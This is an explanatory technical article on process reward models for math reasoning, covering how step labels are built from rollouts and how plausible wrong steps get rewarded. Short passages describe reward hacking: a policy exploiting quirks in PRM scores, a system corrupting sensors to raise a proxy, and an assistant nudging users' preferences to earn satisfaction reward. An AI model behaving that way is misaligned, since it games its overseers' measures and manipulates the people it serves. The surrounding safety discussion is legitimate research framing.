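# Process reward models trained from search-tree rollouts: how step labels are built from final answers, and how plausible but wrong steps get rewarded

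## What a process reward model is and why its labels are made automatically

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution. The solutions usually come from a language model working on a mathematics problem, and developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train the language model further. Building a PRM requires many example steps, each labeled good or bad. People wrote the first such labels by hand. Since 2023, many developers have instead used programs that derive each step's label from the final answer, the one part of a solution that a computer can easily check.

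### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it means a rule for choosing the next action. Here each action adds one step to the solution, usually a line or a paragraph. The prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a short model-generated solution that shows why someone would want to score individual steps. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model's first step correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. Its second step includes the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6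 by 2 to get 12. The final answer is correct, so checking only that answer would miss the error.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. Developers train it on whether final answers are right, so the mask solution enters its training data as a good example. A PRM scores the two steps separately, and a reliable one would mark the first correct and the second wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an ORM as $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, where $p$ is the probability that the final answer in the full response $x$ to question $q$ is correct. It defines a PRM as $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, which takes the question, the earlier steps and the newest step $x_t$, and predicts whether that newest step is correct.

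These names describe what the model outputs, but not where its labels came from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore treats the two separately: training either kind of model does not require data with the matching kind of label. So a developer can train a PRM on labels derived entirely from final answers, and most of the difficulties with automatic labelling come from doing this.

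Developers in 2026 use PRMs to rerank finished solutions and to steer the search while solutions are still half written. In beam search, the policy extends several prefixes at once, and the search uses the PRM's scores to choose which to keep (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). Developers also use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter the solutions that go into the next round of training data, a loop that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) follows from mathematics into code, images and robotics. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs on agents that call software tools, and *ARBOR* (2026) counts them among the established rewards for training search agents. PRMs do not always work well on other kinds of tasks. In the experiments of *PRO-Step* (2026), two existing PRMs, one of them built for mathematics,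 chose among up to 128 answers to questions that depend on looked-up facts. Their choices got worse as the number of answers grew and were often worse than a plain majority vote. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a policy that learns directly from PRM scores can also exploit quirks in them without reasoning any better.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tracked two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems that end in a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the steps on 200 problems per model.

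For the ORM, the researchers gave every step of a sampled solution the same label, based on whether the solution's answer matched the reference. For the PRM, annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something wrong or that a solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and that step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, which is small by later standards.

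| How the policy learned, and how one solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions; ORM reranking | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions; PRM reranking | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only; ORM reranking | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The ORM and the PRM perform about equally well. The small gap in trace error means little, since the figures range from about 0.5% to 6.5% for the PRM and from 0.6% to 8.3% for the ORM, depending on whether one rater or both had to object for an error to count. The policy in the last row, which learned only from whether its answers were right, got almost as many answers right as the others, but about one in eight of its right answers relied on a wrong step.

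Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that the ORM's predictions, though learned from final answers alone, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They also pointed out that in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, and cautioned that the effect might not hold elsewhere. Labelling steps from final answers relies on much the same regularity.

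The second study, from OpenAI, used harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one approach.

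A solution with an obvious blunder teaches a reward model little, so the researchers gave labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly. Each of these contained at least one step on which the PRM was mistaken. In smaller experiments, they estimated that labelling these solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and it remains a standard training set for PRMs.

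Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models by best-of-N. For each test problem, they sampled N solutions from the policy, scored them all with the reward model and checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the percentage of problems answered correctly. A PRM's step scores must first be combined into one score per solution, which they did by multiplying them. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out problems, the conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024) reports 78.2% for the PRM, 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead widened as N grew.

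That comparison was uneven because the ORM was trained on a uniformly sampled set of solutions about ten times larger than the PRM's, while the PRM's set was rich in hard cases. The team therefore ran a second experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and supervised smaller models, all trained on identical solutions. Step labels beat whole-solution labels at every dataset size. An ORM also did better when the large PRM judged whether each solution was sound than when a program checked only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Although the step labels in this experiment came from a model, that model was trained on human labels, and the result is still good evidence that step labels help on hard problems. It need not contradict the near-tie on GSM8K, since Lightman and colleagues interpret their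 curves as showing that a little step supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

### The safety argument

Accuracy was only part of the motive. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, had already argued for supervising how a system works rather than the results it produces. The essay's argument is that nobody can write down a long-term objective completely, so designers train on a measurable proxy. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising that proxy. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution raises it more easily than doing the job, the system will eventually do that. A supervisor who judges each piece of work by whether it was the right thing to do gives the system no such proxy to game.

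Uesato and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical assistant. If its reward is the user's overall satisfaction, it can earn more by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't raise the score of the action that caused it.

Lightman and colleagues applied this to written reasoning. They argued that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, whereas outcome supervision rewards any reasoning that reaches the answer. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called this "an important alignment benefit", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Process supervision improved performance,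 so OpenAI described this as a negative alignment tax, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

This has two weak points. First, as Uesato and colleagues warned, written steps need not reflect the computation inside the network, so approving the steps is not the same as approving the reasoning. Second, the approval comes from whoever supplies the labels. If no people are involved and each step is labeled by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, the PRM is just outcome feedback given step by step. Any remaining safety benefit then depends on how closely "leads to the right answer" tracks "is a step a careful person would accept".

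### ProcessBench and the blind spot of best-of-N

Best-of-N evaluation cannot settle that, because it doesn't check the steps. A PRM that picks the mask solution gets full credit for the answer 12. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also objected that best-of-N results depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions, and they built a test that evaluates the steps directly.

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The test ignores everything after the first error because if a solution wrongly computes $x = 2$ and then does valid algebra with it, people can disagree about whether the later steps are correct. Most PRMs return a number for each step, so the tester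 also needs a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as error-free if no step does.

The headline score combines two accuracies. Write $a_{\text{flawed}}$ for the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and $a_{\text{flawless}}$ for the share of flawless solutions it correctly clears. Then

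$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{flawed}}\, a_{\text{flawless}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{flawless}}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures, which stays close to the lower one. One early PRM found the first error in 32.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and judged 91.7% of the flawless ones correct. Its F1 is 47.9, while an ordinary average would be about 62. A model that approved every solution would score 0% on the flawed solutions and 100% on the flawless ones, for an F1 of zero.

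The expert annotations also show how many errors best-of-N can miss. Among solutions with right final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a right answer was therefore weak evidence that the steps were sound.

### Why people stopped labelling by hand

Labels of this quality are slow and expensive to make. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated so much over the competition problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. Cost also limited earlier studies. Uesato and colleagues used a single dataset because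 recruiting qualified annotators cost so much up front, and Lightman and colleagues could not afford to test their data-collection choices at full scale. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Math-Shepherd* how to label steps without human annotators. Their method uses problems with known answers and a language model, called the completer, that can continue any partial solution. The completer finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of those attempts reach the known answer. They labelled roughly 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, several times as many as PRM800K covers.

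Automatic labelling saves labour but requires more computation, since every step needs its own batch of continuations. Gadetsky and colleagues note that such methods still need problems with known answers. They can also reward wrong steps, as the mask problem shows. A completer that takes over after the second step already has the number 12 in its input. It will very probably give 12 as its answer, so the claim that there are two days in a day will get a good label.

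## Estimating a step's value by sampling continuations and growing a tree

The value of a prefix is the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from there. We can't calculate it directly because it depends on every way the remaining steps could go. All the labelling methods in this section therefore use Monte Carlo estimation. They sample continuations from the prefix to a final answer, called rollouts, and estimate the value from how often these reach the right answer. The methods differ mainly in how they distribute rollouts across prefixes.

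### Math-Shepherd's recipe

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues measured a step by "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They first trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed the duplicates. For each step $s_i$ of each remaining solution, the completer (LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics) received the problem and the solution up to and including $s_i$, and wrote $N = 8$ rollouts. A program compared their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$.

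There are two ways to turn those comparisons into a label. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer:

$$y^{\text{hard}}_{s_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that do:

$$y^{\text{soft}}_{s_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_j = a^*)$$

$\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues trained their main PRM on hard labels, mostly for convenience. A language model can learn a yes-or-no label through ordinary next-word prediction, without any change to the model.

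The roughly 440,000 solutions in the finished dataset average six or seven steps, according to figures in *FROM STATIC TO DYNAMIC* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025). At eight rollouts per step, that makes about 20 million rollouts. Later methods try to reduce this computation.

### Two ways to start a shirt problem

To compare the two labels, suppose a shirt costs $40. The shop takes 25% off, and the customer then pays 10% tax on the reduced price, so the right answer is $33. The policy samples two alternative first steps from the problem alone. Alternative steps that follow the same prefix are called sibling steps.

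Sibling A is 40 × 0.75 = 30, which is correct. Sibling B is 40 − 25 = 15, which treats the 25% discount as $25. The completer generates eight rollouts from each. From A, six end at $33 and two get the tax wrong. From B, seven use the 15 and end at a wrong total, usually 15 × 1.10 = $16.50. The eighth corrects the mistake by going back to the original price and ends at $33.

Both siblings get a hard label of 1. Their soft labels are 6/8 = 0.75 and 1/8 = 0.125. The hard label doesn't distinguish the correct step from the wrong one, because one of the wrong step's eight rollouts repaired the error.

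This gets worse with more sampling. If a prefix has value $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose the true value of sibling B's prefix is 0.125. B then gets a hard label of 1 about 41% of the time with 4 rollouts, 66% with 8, and 99% with 32. Running more rollouts therefore makes the hard label more likely to mark this wrong step as good.

Wang and colleagues saw the same effect. They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared the results with automatic labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at $N = 4$, but agreement fell as $N$ rose further, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels as $N$ grew. With only 160 steps, the 86% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, but it is still well above the 76% or so reached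 by the best of the older techniques, which match each step against a reference solution. Rollout labels from a 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%.

Larger completers also gave better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the problems gave noticeably worse ones. PRMs trained on soft labels performed about as well as PRMs trained on hard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard labels were already good enough. GSM8K solutions are short and fairly easy, so this result may not hold for harder problems.

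### How far eight rollouts can be trusted

A soft label is an estimate from a small sample, and repeating the sampling would probably give a different number. For independent rollouts from a prefix with value $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $N = 8$, the standard error is about 0.18, so a prefix that succeeds half the time will often get a soft label of 0.375 or 0.625. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts for that one step.

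This matters less when the steps' values are far apart. The shirt siblings differ by 0.625, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so eight rollouts will nearly always rank A above B. But if two siblings have true values of 0.75 and 0.5, with eight rollouts each, the weaker one ties with the stronger one about 12% of the time and beats it about 9% of the time. A method that learns from comparisons between siblings will learn from these errors too.

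The formula is also misleading when the observed share is near 0 or 1. If all eight rollouts fail, it gives a standard error of 0, even though a prefix with a true value of 0.31 would produce eight failures about one time in twenty.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises the usual PRM loss function for treating the observed share of successes as if it were the true probability, which can lead the PRM to fit sampling noise. It proposes keeping the count itself, as $K$ successes in $N$ trials. Unlike the soft label, the count distinguishes 1 success in 8 from 4 successes in 32. Both give 0.125, but the second estimate has half the standard error.

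### Reranking with Math-Shepherd labels

Wang and colleagues first tested their PRM by best-of-N, and also used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. For the best-of-N test, they sampled 256 solutions per problem on the GSM8K test set and on MATH500, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. They scored each solution by its lowest step score. The simplest alternative, majority voting, takes the most common final answer without using scores. Wang and colleagues also tried a weighted vote, which ranks each answer by adding up the PRM scores of all the solutions that reach it.

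| Model writing the solutions | Selection method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | Majority vote | 88.0% | 39.4% |
| | ORM | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| | Math-Shepherd PRM | 93.2% | 44.5% |
| | PRM-weighted vote | 92.4% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | Majority vote | 82.6% | 44.2% |
| | ORM | 90.0% | 43.7% |
| | Math-Shepherd PRM | 90.9% | 46.0% |
| | PRM-weighted vote | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | Majority vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
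| | ORM | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| | Math-Shepherd PRM | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| | PRM-weighted vote | 92.5% | 48.1% |

On GSM8K the PRM beats the ORM by about one point, consistent with the near-tie Uesato and colleagues found on the same problems. On MATH500 it leads by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and the ORM is hardly better than a plain vote. Both models learned from final answers alone, with no human judgement of steps, so the gain comes from using the final answer to label every step.

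A reward model also has to be strong enough to judge the solutions it is given. When Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to select among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the results were worse than those from majority voting.

In the same experiments, the PRM with automatic labels beat one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, on MATH. This does not by itself show that the automatic labels were better. Wang and colleagues give two explanations unrelated to label quality: their dataset was four times as large, and the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4, whose style differs from that of the open models under test. They also say that the effect of label noise on their PRM remains undetermined.

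### OmegaPRM: searching for the first error

Math-Shepherd samples the same number of continuations from every step. Lightman and colleagues had already trained good PRMs on labels that stopped at the first error in a wrong solution, and finding that error doesn't require much of this sampling. OmegaPRM, which Liangchen Luo and colleagues at Google presented in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, finds it by binary search.

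The search takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs $k$ rollouts from its midpoint. If at least one rollout succeeds, meaning it reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half. If none succeeds, it looks in the first half. It repeats this on the remaining steps until only one is left. In the paper's example, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, then half of those from step 6, then none of those from step 7, so step 7 is the first error.

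For a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to $k \log M$ with binary search and $kM$ when every step is tested. With 16 steps and 8 rollouts per test, that is 32 rollouts instead of 128. The practical saving is smaller when solutions are short. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, used both methods to label the same 800 wrong solutions, which averaged about ten steps. Testing the steps in order took 4,204 tests, and binary search took 2,620. With binary search, the completers also generated 44.5% fewer tokens (word fragments). This saving was larger than the saving in tests, probably because binary search starts further into the solution, so its rollouts are shorter.

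Luo and colleagues also reduced computation by keeping the rollouts. Each test of a prefix generates eight new solutions from that point. Math-Shepherd discards them after counting the correct ones, while OmegaPRM stores them in a tree. The root is the bare problem, each node is a prefix with its rollouts and estimated value, and each edge is one or more steps. The next binary search can examine any stored rollout that ends in a wrong answer, adding more nodes to the tree.

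The algorithm must then choose which stored rollout to search next. It draws from prefixes where some rollouts succeeded and others failed, and gives each rollout $r$ from prefix $s$ the score

$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1 - \mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the estimated value of the prefix and $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. The first factor favours prefixes from which the completer usually succeeds, and the second counts mildly against long rollouts. The algorithm adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited, then picks the rollout with the highest total.

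In the shirt problem, a failed 100-token rollout from sibling A scores $0.5^{0.25} \times 0.9^{0.2} \approx 0.82$, and one of the same length from sibling B scores about 0.53, so the algorithm searches A's rollout first. If that rollout calculated the tax as 10% of the original $40 and ended at $34, the search will find the tax step, a plausible mistake in a solution that was going well. Luo and colleagues designed the rule to find such errors, following Lightman and colleagues, who had selected convincing wrong answers for their human labellers.

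Luo and colleagues ran up to 100 searches on each of about 12,000 MATH training problems, after dropping those the model always or never solved. They report that the same computing budget produced 15 million labelled examples with OmegaPRM and 200,000 with testing every step, a 75-fold gain. Binary search cuts the number of tests only about fourfold at 16 steps, so most of the gain must come from reusing the tree. Examples from one tree share prefixes and rollouts, so the 15 million carry much less information than 15 million independent examples would. They trained on a random tenth of the set.

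### What the larger dataset bought

To test the result, Luo and colleagues trained PRMs on several datasets and used each PRM to weight a vote among 64 solutions. Gemini Pro is Google's own model, which they had tuned on mathematics, and Gemma 2 27B is an open model.

| Selection among 64 solutions | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
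| Majority vote | 67.2% | 54.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Weighted by PRM, Math-Shepherd data | 67.2% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| Weighted by PRM, every step tested with Gemini | 67.2% | 55.2% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Weighted by PRM, PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Weighted by PRM, OmegaPRM data | 69.4% | 58.2% | 93.6% | 92.2% |

OmegaPRM scores highest in every column, by small margins. With Gemini Pro on MATH500, it beats plain majority voting by 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. The paper's abstract reports a much larger improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, because it compares OmegaPRM with the accuracy of a single attempt. Majority voting without a reward model accounts for 16.2 of those 18.4 points.

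The fairest comparison is with the third row, where the same Gemini model produced the labels by testing every step. The OmegaPRM data is better by 0.8 to 3 points, which suggests that labels chosen this way are useful even though they take less computation to produce. It doesn't show that the individual labels are better, because the OmegaPRM set is probably several times larger and was deliberately built to include more plausible errors.

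### When one lucky recovery misdirects the search

Luo and colleagues state that the binary search assumes there are no false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a wrong step that gets a good label because rollouts from it still reach the right answer, and a false negative is a correct step that gets a bad label because rollouts from it fail.

Sibling B violates the assumption. One of its eight rollouts recovered, so its estimated value is above zero and OmegaPRM treats the prefix as correct. When the algorithm later picks one of B's failed rollouts, it searches for the error only after B. The next step in that rollout is 15 × 1.10 = 16.50, which is correct arithmetic. If all eight rollouts from that step fail, the search labels this valid multiplication as the first error, even though the mistake was in B.

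In a longer solution, the search can misplace the first error by more steps. Suppose the first error is at step 3 of 8, and the completer recovers from it one time in eight. The search tests step 4 first. With eight rollouts, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, the search moves to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to the earlier steps, where the error is. Even if the completer recovers only 2% of the time, the first test misses the error in about 15% of cases.

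The damage depends on how the developer assigns the labels. Sun and colleagues describe a common convention that labels every step before the located error as correct and the later ones as incorrect. A single recovery in the example then causes step 3 to be labeled correct, along with step 4, which builds on it. Soft labels limit the harm because a tested prefix keeps its low value of 0.125, but the search still ends up in the wrong half. Testing every step separately is slower, but a lucky rollout then affects only the label of the step it started from.

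The search can also err in the other direction. If a prefix is correct but hard to finish, with a value of 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search then looks for an error among correct steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that, with few rollouts per prefix, zero estimates are common and higher success rates can follow them later in the same solution. A binary search misses these later increases because it treats the first zero as final and never tests the steps after it.

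Running more rollouts reduces false zeros but gives the completer more chances to recover from real errors. If a single success is enough to label a prefix correct, no number of rollouts fixes both problems.

Developers have still used the rule on a large scale. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a search that applied the same one-success test to about 553,000 wrong solutions to problems with images. To balance the data, its developers added about 180,000 solutions with right answers and marked every step in them as correct, including any that were wrong.

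### Passing values back from the leaves

OmegaPRM builds its tree with a version of Monte Carlo tree search that leaves out a central part. The standard version repeats four phases (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). In selection, the algorithm walks down from the root, choosing branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. In expansion, it adds new steps at the end of the path. In simulation, it runs a rollout from there. In backpropagation, it uses the result to update the record of every step on the path.

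OmegaPRM omits the last phase, backpropagation, which uses each rollout's result to update the estimates of all the steps that led to it. In OmegaPRM, a rollout changes the estimate only for the prefix it started from, so every new prefix needs its own batch of eight rollouts.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, kept the backpropagation and dropped most of the rollouts. They added a small output layer to the policy so that the same network also predicts the value of a prefix, on a scale from −1 (certain to fail) to 1 (certain to succeed). When the search reaches a new node $s$, it records

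$$\hat{V}(s) = \begin{cases} \pm 1, \text{ from checking the answer} & \text{if the solution is finished} \\ V_\phi(s), \text{ the network's prediction} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The estimate for an earlier step $a$ taken from prefix $s$ is the average over all the searches that passed through it:

$$\hat{Q}(s, a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{j} \hat{V}^{(j)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of those searches. Suppose three searches pass through sibling A. One finishes at $33 and records 1, another finishes at $34 and records −1, and the third stops at an unfinished solution, which the network scores 0.6. Sibling A's estimate is then (1 − 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.2, equivalent to a 60% chance of success. This estimate doesn't use a batch of eight rollouts from A, and the same three results also update any steps before and after A on those paths.

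At first the value layer predicts numbers near 0, so all the information comes from finished solutions. Chen and colleagues built ten trees for each of about 15,000 problems, trained both the policy and the value layer on the results, and repeated this for three rounds. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes Python code to help with its calculations. The base model solved 33.2% of MATH problems. After training, it solved 53.6% with one attempt per problem, and 66.3% when the value layer guided a beam search that kept three partial solutions at a time.

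Part of that last gain comes from sampling more. A majority vote over five solutions from the trained model reached 61.8%. A beam search that sampled five next steps and kept one reached 62.8%, so the value layer adds about one percentage point with roughly comparable sampling. Beam search is also much faster than a full tree search, which reached 64.0% but took 10.1 seconds per problem, compared with 2.3 seconds for the three-way beam.

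The main risk is that the value layer learns partly from its own predictions. If it is wrong about a type of prefix, its error enters the averages and then the next round's training targets. Finished solutions correct this over time, but only where the search reaches them. On test problems, Chen and colleagues found that the value layer's scores for wrong solutions clustered near −1 and near 1, so it was confident that some wrong solutions were correct.

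Search also changes what a step's value measures. A Math-Shepherd label estimates how often the completer succeeds on its own. AlphaMath keeps returning to branches that look good, so its averages measure how often a guided search succeeds. Systems also differ in how they combine results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list typical choices in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey that also notes the growing use of tree search to make step labels. Mathematics systems tend to average, code generators often keep the best result found below a step, and systems that look up facts may keep the worst. When only finished rollouts are used, the average corresponds to the soft label and the maximum to the hard label. A system that keeps the maximum would give sibling B the highest possible score for its single recovery.

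### Spending rollouts where the estimate is uncertain

Another way to save computation is to keep the rollouts but vary their number. The standard error is largest at a value of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so giving every prefix the same number of rollouts uses too many on clear cases and too few on doubtful ones. Ma and colleagues' Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS) therefore starts with 6 rollouts per prefix and adds more until the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32.

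To judge precision they use the Wilson interval, whose half-width after $n$ rollouts with success rate $\hat{p}$ is

$$\delta = \frac{z}{1 + z^2/n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

where $z$ sets the level of confidence. The second term under the root keeps the uncertainty above zero even when every rollout fails, which the simpler formula does not.

AMCS also sorts the rollouts into three clusters by length and by the model's confidence, and tracks the uncertainty of each cluster. New rollouts all start from the same prefix and can land in any cluster. The final estimate weights each cluster by its size, so it equals total successes divided by total rollouts, which is an ordinary soft label. The clusters therefore affect only how many rollouts are used to compute the label.

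Prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7. Ma and colleagues compare this with a fixed budget of 16, though Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both used 8. At a value of 0.5, going from 16 rollouts to 20 lowers the standard error only from 0.125 to 0.11, so the larger benefit is the rollouts saved on prefixes with values below 0.2 or above 0.8.

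Stopping early can mislabel a prefix after a short run of bad luck. A prefix with a true value of 0.3 fails six times in a row about 12% of the time, and a method that stops there records a zero. Sun and colleagues used a stopping rule that guards against this. They sampled at least 16 rollouts from the bare problem and continued, up to 72, until at least 10 had succeeded, so hard problems got larger samples. They also started the binary search earlier in solutions to hard problems, where first errors tend to come sooner. Compared with checking the steps in order, these changes together cut the tokens generated by 64%, while plain binary search cut them by 44.5%. Nearly all of the extra saving came from running fewer rollouts, since the number of steps tested hardly changed.

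It is less clear how much adaptive sampling improves the finished PRM. Ma and colleagues trained one on about 200,000 AMCS examples. Choosing among four solutions written by GLM-4-9B, an open model, it selected right answers on 77.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.2% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. But they describe their training problems as coming from MATH500 and GSM8K, so the PRM had probably been trained on the test problems. Results were mixed on two harder sets outside its training data. It scored 19.3% on OlympiadBench and 17.8% on Omni-MATH, compared with 19.6% and 15.5% for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

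## Turning estimates into comparisons between sibling steps

A step's soft label depends on the difficulty of the rest of the problem as well as on the step itself. A correct first step on an Olympiad problem might lead to the right answer in only one rollout out of eight because the remaining steps are hard. In the shirt problem, sibling B takes off $25 instead of 25%, and it also led to the right answer in one rollout out of eight. Both steps get a soft label of 0.125, although one is correct and the other is wrong.

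Comparing siblings removes this confusion. They follow the same prefix, so they face the same problem and inherit the same earlier steps, including any mistakes. If one sibling does better than the other, the reason is either the step itself or luck in the sampling. (Subtracting the value of the shared prefix from both would leave their order unchanged.)

The size of the gap still depends on the problem. If the completer rarely finishes a problem even after a perfect start, a correct step and a wrong one might have values of 0.05 and 0.01. With eight rollouts from each, all sixteen fail about 61% of the time, so both estimates are zero and the steps can't be ranked.

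### A target built from two success rates

OmegaPRM's trees contain many prefixes with several alternative next steps. In an appendix to *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo and colleagues derive a training target for such pairs. Let $p$ be the estimated value of sibling A and $q$ that of sibling B, and imagine one further rollout from each. A succeeds alone with probability $p(1-q)$, B succeeds alone with probability $(1-p)q$, and otherwise both succeed or both fail. Counting a tie as half a win for each sibling gives

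$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$$

In the shirt problem, $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.125$. A wins 65.625% of the time and ties 31.25% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the target is 0.8125.

The PRM gives siblings A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into win probabilities, predicts that A beats B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training moves this prediction towards the target. For the shirt pair alone, a score gap of about 1.47 fits best.

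The target rises linearly with $p$ and falls linearly with $q$, so random errors in the two estimates average out over many pairs. However, Luo and colleagues use the formula only when both siblings have at least one success. They call the case where one sibling has none straightforward, which presumably means a target of 1. That would treat small differences as certain. For example, if two siblings both have a true value of 0.125, exactly one of them gets no successes in eight rollouts about 45% of the time.

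A ranking loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to both $r_A$ and $r_B$ doesn't change their difference, so a model trained only on sibling comparisons learns which step is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Luo and colleagues trained their main PRM on soft labels, which did better than pairwise training in their own test.

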